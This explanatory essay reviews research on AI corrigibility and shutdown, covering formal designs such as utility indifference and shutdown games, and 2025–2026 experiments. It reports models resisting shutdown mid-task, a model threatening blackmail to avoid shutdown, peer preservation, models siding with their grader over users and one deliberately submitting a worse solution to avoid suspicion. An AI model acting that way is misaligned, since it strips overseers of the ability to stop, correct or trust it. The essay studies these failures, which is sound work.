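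Carey discusses a proposal from Milli and colleagues (2017) in which an agent tests its model of the human before relying on it. The agent does whatever the human suggests for a set number of steps, then acts on its own judgement only if its model has predicted her suggestions accurately. Otherwise it keeps deferring. This catches many errors, but not errors in how the agent classifies actions. Suppose the agent can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, and performs the bad one whenever it chooses for itself. If the human always suggests the good action, the agent sees her choose the same action it predicted, so it scores its predictions as perfect and starts performing the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the agent will never shut down again after it stops deferring.

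Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of serious errors, since people need it most when something else has gone wrong. He recommends a small, separate module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that overrides the agent when it receives a shutdown command. In his example, the human gets a positive result again if the AI must obey the command. She can get 0.9 on average by recommending the safe path and ordering a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. But if the faulty AI can reach the same payoff by a route on which she can't give the order, it takes that route. The AI must therefore also have no incentive to avoid or disable the module.

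## Designs that remove the reason to block or steer correction

An agent that learns its goal from people has a reason to listen to them, but it may also have a reason to influence what they say. If their answer determines its goal, the agent can do better by steering them toward the goal that is easiest to achieve. Researchers have proposed several designs that try to remove both this motive and the motive to block correction.

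### Choosing one's own values

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the problem with an agent that is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask its programmers which value is right, and their answer will settle the question.

If both answers are equally likely, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Without asking, the agent's best option is to cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it should ask, but a flaw in the design can reverse this in two ways.

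- The agent may judge its later acts by the values it has now. A cake baked after the answer "cake" then counts for only 0.5, and three deaths after the answer "death" count for 1.5. Asking is worth 1 on average, so the agent doesn't ask.
- The agent may judge its later acts by its later values, but foresee the answer. If it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake", asking is worth 1, while not asking leaves it evenly split and is still worth 1.5. It prefers not to ask, although it knows what it would hear. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask, and would give up some utility to get the answer.

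To prevent the second flaw, Armstrong requires that for every possible goal u and every act a,

average of P(u is right) after a = P(u is right) now

He calls this "conservation of expected ethics". It resembles the rule that an agent can't expect a sensor reading to move its probabilities in a particular direction. An agent that knows the programmers will say "cake" must already value only cakes, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet.

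An agent can meet this condition and still avoid asking the programmers whether cakes or deaths are right. Suppose it can make three of one or one of the other, and will find out which is easier to make before it acts. If it doesn't ask, it makes three of the easier thing, for an expected utility of 1.5. If it expects the programmers to say that the harder thing is right, asking is worth only 1, so it doesn't ask. The condition still holds because cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the harder thing, so asking leaves the average probability of each being right at 0.5. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact, such as that cakes are harder to make. He adds that nobody has a clear way to build such an agent, and that the requirement may be too strict to be useful.

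### Learning a goal while pursuing it

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. In its main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, whichever the first parent it asks recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose its career by choosing whom to ask first. The paper calls this kind of learning process riggable.

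Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whatever its career. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by both a banker's standards and a doctor's.

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a version of this example in a small grid world, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither. Without an answer, it gave each career's reward a weight of 0.5, so going straight for the banker's money seemed to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the correct standard, the agent scored −0.1, but it could have scored 0.9 by fetching the doctor's stethoscope.

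An agent that cannot shift the average may still manipulate its goal. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the reward if its side loses. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps. Armstrong's stricter requirement rules this out because, if the coin lands heads, which side the agent wants to win depends on whether it swapped.

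A safer kind of process, which Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable, makes the goal depend only on facts that the agent can discover but not affect. For example, an agent can only read a goal that somebody sealed in an envelope an hour ago, but if the envelope will be filled in an hour's time, the agent can write the goal itself. The agent also can't affect a goal defined as whatever people would have written had they never switched it on. In the grid world, Armstrong and colleagues defined the correct career as whatever the mother would have said. An agent built to pursue that career beat the ordinary learner in three of four set-ups and tied in the other.

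But people can't easily revise such a goal later. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs will be riggable. Designers would have to settle much in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". That is awkward, since people want to be able to correct an agent mainly because they expect to get some of these decisions wrong.

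### Reading incentives off a diagram

A causal influence diagram can sometimes show designers whether an agent has a use for a signal, or a motive to steer it, before they know any probabilities or utilities. The diagram has a node for each chance event, decision and utility, and arrows from causes to effects. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before it decides.

An observation X is useless for a decision D if someone who knew the decision and everything else the agent sees would learn nothing from X about any utility that D can affect. The designer can delete the arrow from any useless observation to the decision. Deleting one arrow can make another observation useless, so the designer repeats this check until there are none left to delete.

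In the factory, a supervisor's verdict on a batch normally passes the test because it gives the agent new information about the bolts. If the supervisor only repeats a sensor reading that the agent has already seen, the verdict adds no information and the arrow is removed.

Earlier researchers had proved that an observation whose arrow is deleted has no value to the agent, whatever the probabilities and utilities. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved a converse in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. For a broad class of diagrams, if the arrow from a chance event survives, observing that event is valuable for some choice of probabilities and utilities. In their simplest case, an agent scores 1 for matching a random bit, and seeing the bit raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1. A surviving arrow shows only that an observation could be valuable.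 The 70% and 80% sensors from the earlier batch example have the same diagram, but only the 80% sensor is valuable to the agent.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar test for steering. An agent may have an "instrumental control incentive" over something if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its utility. Such a chain exists if the factory agent's conduct affects whether the supervisor orders a stop, and the order affects how many bolts the agent makes. Breaking the chain in the agent's calculations removes the motive to steer, but the agent may still affect the order by accident. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) uses the broader term "impact incentive" to cover side effects as well.

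### Compensating the agent for a correction

The oldest of these designs removes the reason to block or steer correction by adjusting the agent's utility. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A highly intelligent AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it defected. Armstrong's solution is to make the AI indifferent to whether the detonator works.

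His 2015 paper extends this to changes of goal. The signal to change passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it. When the agent's goal changes from u to v, its utility becomes

v − E(v if the signal gets through) + E(u if the device blocks it)

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The subtracted term is what the agent expects to achieve under the new goal, and the added term is what it would have expected under the old one.

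In the earlier correction example, the factory agent would make 100,000 threaded pieces of steel if left alone and 70,000 load-bearing bolts if corrected. With the adjustment, its utility after the correction is the number of load-bearing bolts − 70,000 + 100,000. It expects this utility to be 100,000, the same as without the correction, so it wouldn't give up even one piece of steel to prevent the correction or to bring it about. Each extra load-bearing bolt still adds 1 to its utility, so the corrected agent pursues its new goal fully.

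Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe one effect of such methods as "effective disbelief". The agent knows that people may press the button, but acts as though they never will. This causes several problems:

- The agent has no reason to keep the button working. Armstrong notes that it may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials.
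- It will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain now. The factory agent would use up all the steel suitable for load-bearing bolts to make one more threaded piece before the correction.
- It may build helpers that ignore orders to stop, as Soares and colleagues point out.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe an improved version that Taylor proposed in 2016, called causal indifference. The agent maximises

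E(task utility if nobody orders a stop) + E(shutdown utility if somebody does)

and treats the order as something set from outside, which its own acts can't make more or less likely. Suppose the factory agent is building another production line, which will make 1,000 bolts, or 990 if the agent fits a stop control. An agent with utility indifference plans as if nobody will order a stop, so it leaves the control out. If an agent with causal indifference loses 500 for running on after an order, it compares 990 + 0 with 1,000 − 500 and fits the control. It still has no reason to tell the supervisor what she would need to know to give the right order.

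### Keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns

Agents that learn from experience can learn the wrong lesson from interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, somebody has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore brings 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, although its owners care more about the boxes outside.

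Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. When somebody calls for an interruption, the robot switches to a separate policy, such as standing still, with probability θ. This probability starts below 1, so the robot can still explore enough to learn, and rises towards 1 over time. The robot is "safely interruptible" if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to choose its actions as though nobody would interrupt it again.

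"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning, a common algorithm, can already meet the paper's definition of safe interruptibility. Q-learning values an action by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best action available next, whether or not the robot then takes that action. Forcing the robot to do something else next therefore doesn't lower the estimate. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the action the robot actually takes next, even if that action is forced, so it learns to avoid interruptions unless designers modify it.

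The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite world in which the robot can get from any state to any other. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the robot the right reward function, so their method protects learning from interruptions but does not correct a bad goal. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several agents learning together, where interrupting one also changes what the others experience.

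### Shutdown games

An agent can be indifferent to shutdown and still harm the person who can shut it down. Carey and Everitt worked out which conditions would protect that person. In their shutdown game, an AI acts, a person decides whether to order a shutdown, and the AI decides whether to obey. In their example, a chatbot whose goal is to keep people talking might steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new chat window after she does.

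They measure the result by the user's utility, with 0 as neutral, and prove that her expected utility is never negative if three conditions hold:

- The AI is obedient: it shuts down, along with any helpers it has created, whenever she orders it to.
- She is vigilant: she orders a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would expect to do worse by letting the AI continue.
- The AI is cautious: the expected utility of shutting it down is at least 0.

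The proof is short. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, she gives the order and the AI stops. In every other case, the expected result is at least as good as stopping. She therefore does at least as well overall as if the AI always stopped, and caution means that always stopping is worth at least 0.

Caution is needed because an AI could make itself indispensable. Suppose an AI has wired itself into a factory's cooling system, so that its owner loses 10 if she shuts it down and 5 if she leaves it on. A vigilant owner would leave it on and lose 5, even though the AI has never disobeyed her.

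The conditions don't exclude every kind of manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer and also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because the overall result is positive.

An AI could also ignore orders and judge for itself when it should stop. This may serve its overseer as well as obedience would until she changes her mind, for instance if she comes to want an AI that does as she says. Carey and Everitt proved that an obedient AI never leaves its overseer worse off than a shutdown would, however her values change, provided she remains vigilant. This isn't guaranteed if the AI sometimes disobeys or lets her vigilance lapse.

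The most direct way to build such an AI is to have it maximise its task reward subject to the three conditions. But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the person's true utility function, and designers who knew that function could tell the AI to maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, tools for detecting lies, and penalties for effects that are hard to reverse. They expect some of these to fall short, because the proof requires the person to be vigilant with certainty.

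### Ranking deference above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores, weighted so that the more important ones always outweigh the less important ones. From most to least important, they reward deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The deference score is +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off. The task score lies between −B and B.

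By waiting when it could have acted at once, the agent gains 2α₁, where α₁ is the weight on deference. Let α₃, α₄ and α₅ be the weights on truth, reversibility and the task. These three scores can favour acting by at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, and the switch score can't favour it at all, since waiting leaves the switch alone. The agent therefore always waits if

2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

With B = 10 and weights of 73, 42, 41 and 1, the left side is 146 and the right side is 145. The agent waits no matter how much the task is worth or how erratic the human is. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, would bypass an erratic human if it were confident enough in its plan.

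Soares and colleagues argued against adding penalties to a utility function because an agent that would gain by misleading its programmers will look for ways to do so that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared such penalties to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. Nayebi's weights make the incentive to mislead much weaker, because nothing the agent gains on a task can make up for what it loses by lying, but the agent still needs an accurate definition of each score. A true but misleading statement, for example, doesn't lower the truth score and can lower only the reversibility score.

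Nayebi shows that an agent can be fully correctable and still leave people worse off, so his guarantee of benefit also relies on Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution. He describes his framework as a guide to what designers should measure, not a ready-made solution for current language models. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

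The many-round version of the theorem is more seriously limited, because it covers only extremely short-sighted agents. It requires the gaps between the weights to exceed an amount that grows with how much the agent cares about the future, and the printed conditions can hold only if the agent values each round less than a ninth as much as the one before. The design might still work for other agents.

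### Agents that want to be switched off

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. People get useful work from it by blocking its access to shutdown until it has done what they want, for example by locking the shutdown button in a safe. If the AI learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off, so the goal works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

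Shutdown is also easier to define and reward than human flourishing. An AI that has shut down can't keep checking whether it succeeded, unlike the agent that endlessly recounts its paperclips.

The main objection, from Soares and colleagues, is that an agent that values shutdown highly but can't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that people could then shut the agent down and improve the set-up for the next version. They suggest a slow shutdown that first cuts the AI's computing power so far that it can't keep manipulating anyone, which would make misbehaving a worse route to shutdown than doing the work. Their reply is convincing for their own example, an AI that produces disturbing pictures when its users want cute animals, but much less so for an AI whose quickest way to alarm people would do permanent damage.

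The AI might also learn a slightly different goal. If it valued pressing the button for its own sake, it would have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing. If it regarded all its copies as parts of itself, it might try to destroy the world to make sure none survived. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that their AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so people can stop it but may not be able to correct it.

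### Written rules

AI developers also set priorities in writing. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), Microsoft's draft code for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

If the factory agent loses 5,000 units of utility by bypassing its supervisor, it will bypass her whenever it gains more than that by doing so. A rule against bypassing her removes that option before the agent compares the others, so the size of the gain makes no difference. Raz thought a binding directive works this way for an employee. Nayebi's weights have the same effect only because the task score has an upper limit.

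An agent can follow a strict rule in every situation only if it always has a permitted option. Microsoft's draft provides one by letting a model stop and leave its work undone when it could finish only by evading a safeguard.

Rules also have weaknesses. A ban on any action that might conceivably disable the off switch would forbid almost everything, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. As with penalties, an agent that still wants as many bolts as possible gains by reading a rule narrowly and looking for cases it doesn't cover.

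A model also has to learn to treat a written rule as binding. Training might instead teach it to treat the rule as one more consideration, with a large but finite weight. At the time of publication, Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, and it planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

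## What trained AI systems do when oversight conflicts with the task

A language model that keeps working after an order to stop may have calculated, as a maximiser would, that stopping would prevent it from completing the task. Alternatively, training may have given it a habit of finishing tasks, regardless of what finishing is worth. It may also be unsure which of two conflicting instructions its user wants it to follow. Or it may be doing whatever it expects will earn a high score from its grader, the automated process that evaluates its work during training. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence for each explanation, though none was designed to separate all four.

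### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave 13 leading models maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned the models that running the command again would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

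In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and nothing to indicate that shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the message added that the models should comply even if this interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

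The results for GPT-5 and o3 fit a utility maximiser whose goal is to do whatever the user asked. Shutdown prevents it from finishing the task, but when the user tells it to allow shutdown, doing so becomes part of the task. Grok 4's results fit less well, because it resisted shutdown two times in three even after the user had said that shutdown mattered more than finishing. A trained habit of finishing tasks seems a more likely explanation for Grok 4, although the experiment didn't test for one.

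### Were the instructions ambiguous?

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Google DeepMind, 2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda argued that the models were mostly unsure what the user wanted. They built a similar test, in which a model had to collect several maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. The shutdown warning came with the third problem, so a model that complied could never submit anything. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 1,000 episodes of each version.

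| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying comes before all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

The researchers counted the model as complying only if it immediately fetched the next problem, which it did in 7% of episodes. In the other 93%, it often just tried to save its answers or submit them early, rather than sabotage the shutdown.

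The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes. (With no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind expects that resistance might reappear in a modified test.)

The model's written reasoning supports the explanation. After the advance warning, Gemini did not comply immediately in 16% of episodes, and in 89% of those it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Its reasoning also repeatedly mentioned the need to finish the task or save its progress. One of the researchers compared Gemini to someone in an escape room who is told that taking the key will end the game early. The player may well conclude that the puzzle is to get the key without ending the game.

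Small changes in wording also had large effects. Palisade's clarified instructions didn't eliminate resistance, and they worked less well than Google DeepMind's even in Google DeepMind's version of the test. An agent with a settled view of its goal shouldn't respond so differently to two messages with nearly the same meaning, so the difference suggests confusion more than precise calculation. Telling Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced made no difference, which is evidence against a strong drive to survive.

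### The counter-reply

Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete the task, and they never claimed to have found a survival drive. The two teams still disagree about whether a clear enough instruction always works, because Palisade's strongest wording didn't eliminate resistance in every model.

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected to the word "ambiguity". The commenter argued that the model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing, as it would for almost any task, unless an instruction outweighs that reason. If so, the success of a clear instruction shows only that current models give more weight to instructions than to finishing the task. Developers can't write an instruction for every harmful shortcut, and the commenter expected this kind of reasoning to become stronger as models are trained on longer tasks. Another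 commenter doubted that the original warning was ambiguous, since someone told before a maths quiz to let a visitor take their pen would not normally hide it.

One reply distinguished between avoiding shutdown to complete a task the user has just set and avoiding it because training has instilled a lasting goal. In the first case, the user can also say that shutdown takes priority. The commenter answered that a model without any lasting goal could still work out afresh in every session that staying on helps.

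Both sides can explain every row of the table. A model that maximises success at the task as instructed would also comply when the task is finished or when the instructions put shutdown first. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to test a model whose trained goal conflicts with shutdown, with no conflicting instructions from the user. One of the Google DeepMind researchers expected resistance to be stronger in such a test.

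Thorstad gives four reasons for not inferring much about catastrophic risk from Palisade's results. The task involved no significant harm, it was a single task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and Google DeepMind's clearer instructions removed the resistance. The evidence for the last reason is incomplete, because Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini but not Grok 4, the model that had resisted most persistently. All of these models date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

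### Patterns learned from people

In some experiments, models went beyond finishing a task. Thorstad describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The threat is consistent with calculation, since the affair was the model's only leverage, but also with imitation, since human writing contains many stories of blackmail.

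Researchers at the University of California studied peer preservation, their term for models acting to keep other models running. Fortune (2026) reports that this happened more often when a model had information that other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that models may be reproducing a pattern from human data, in which people protect relatives and even strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Both suggestions point to a trained habit. A model that pursued only its own task would have no obvious reason to protect another model, unless it needed that model's help.

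### What the grader wants

A model that tries to please its grader resembles the factory agent that values the counter's reading rather than the bolts. It behaves identically to a model that pursues what the developers intended, as long as the grader rewards what they intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

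The study used checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, from a reinforcement learning run for o3. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader's scores shape its later behaviour. This run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Any difference in style between the code the two copies then wrote showed whose preference the model followed.

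The researchers had to name both parties. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models assumed that the others shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

A model might disbelieve a direct statement of what the grader wanted, or recognise it as a test, so the researchers used documents instead. They checked the method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the party each model had been trained to please every time.

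On average across 14 coding tests, later o3 checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, though the size of this trend varied from test to test. Their choices between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

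| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, its odds of breaking the promise roughly doubled at the early checkpoint and rose nearly 70-fold at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke the promise at about this higher rate before reading any documents, as one would expect if it had assumed that the grader rewarded finishing.

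This is the clearest evidence here for pursuit of reward. A habit of finishing tasks wouldn't produce such a large effect when only the model's belief about the grader changed. Confusion is a poor explanation too, because the model's reasoning often acknowledged the conflict. The result also fits a utility calculation with reward as the utility, but Højmark and colleagues varied only which choice earned the reward, not how much, so they didn't test whether the model weighs one amount against another. Their measure also doesn't show whether the model wants reward for itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

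A model like this listens to its overseers as long as it believes the grader rewards it for doing so. It may therefore do well on safety tests but behave differently where it expects no grader or thinks the grader is easy to fool. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

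The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after a similar stage of training, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this kind produces a reward-seeker.

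### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The variety of the training tasks might explain such differences. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to work out when reinforcement learning favours reasoning about reward over habits that earn reward without such reasoning. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

An invented example shows why. Suppose each kind of task has a habit that works only on that kind of task and starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. Training lasts 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that works on that round's task.

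- With one kind of task, the habit and reward-seeking both double 20 times, so the habit stays 1,000 times as common.
- With two kinds, each habit doubles only 10 times while reward-seeking doubles 20 times, which is just enough for it to catch up.
- With four kinds, each habit doubles 5 times, and reward-seeking ends up about 33 times as common as any of them.

The model in *Physics of RL* behaves similarly. Reward-seeking that is rarer at the start can still dominate by the end of training, but this requires more variety.

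The argument applies to anything that transfers between tasks, including arithmetic and, if the grader rewards it as reliably, a disposition to do what users intend. A variety of tasks therefore favours reward-seeking over narrow habits, but favours it over doing what users intend only where the grader rewards something users don't intend.

Arguments about how traits spread in training have so far been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

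### Asking and checking at a price

The calculation also predicts that a model will ask a question or check its work when the expected improvement is worth more than the time or reward it gives up. The shutdown experiments didn't set a penalty for asking. Under Google DeepMind's scoring, a model that paused to ask which instruction came first would have counted as non-compliant. A direct test would keep the task the same and vary the penalty for asking a question. The plant-watering robots described earlier did face such a penalty, but they were learning a single simulated task, so they are weak evidence about language models.

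Training could also determine whether a model asks its overseers questions, without any calculation by the model. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers a test environment in which an automated scorer checks only whether the model completed the task. The model is then rewarded for completing the task even when a person would have wanted it to stop. Asking a question brings no reward unless the answer helps the model finish, and if questions use up limited time, training will tend to remove them. The model might then keep its habit of not asking in a job where one question could prevent an expensive mistake.
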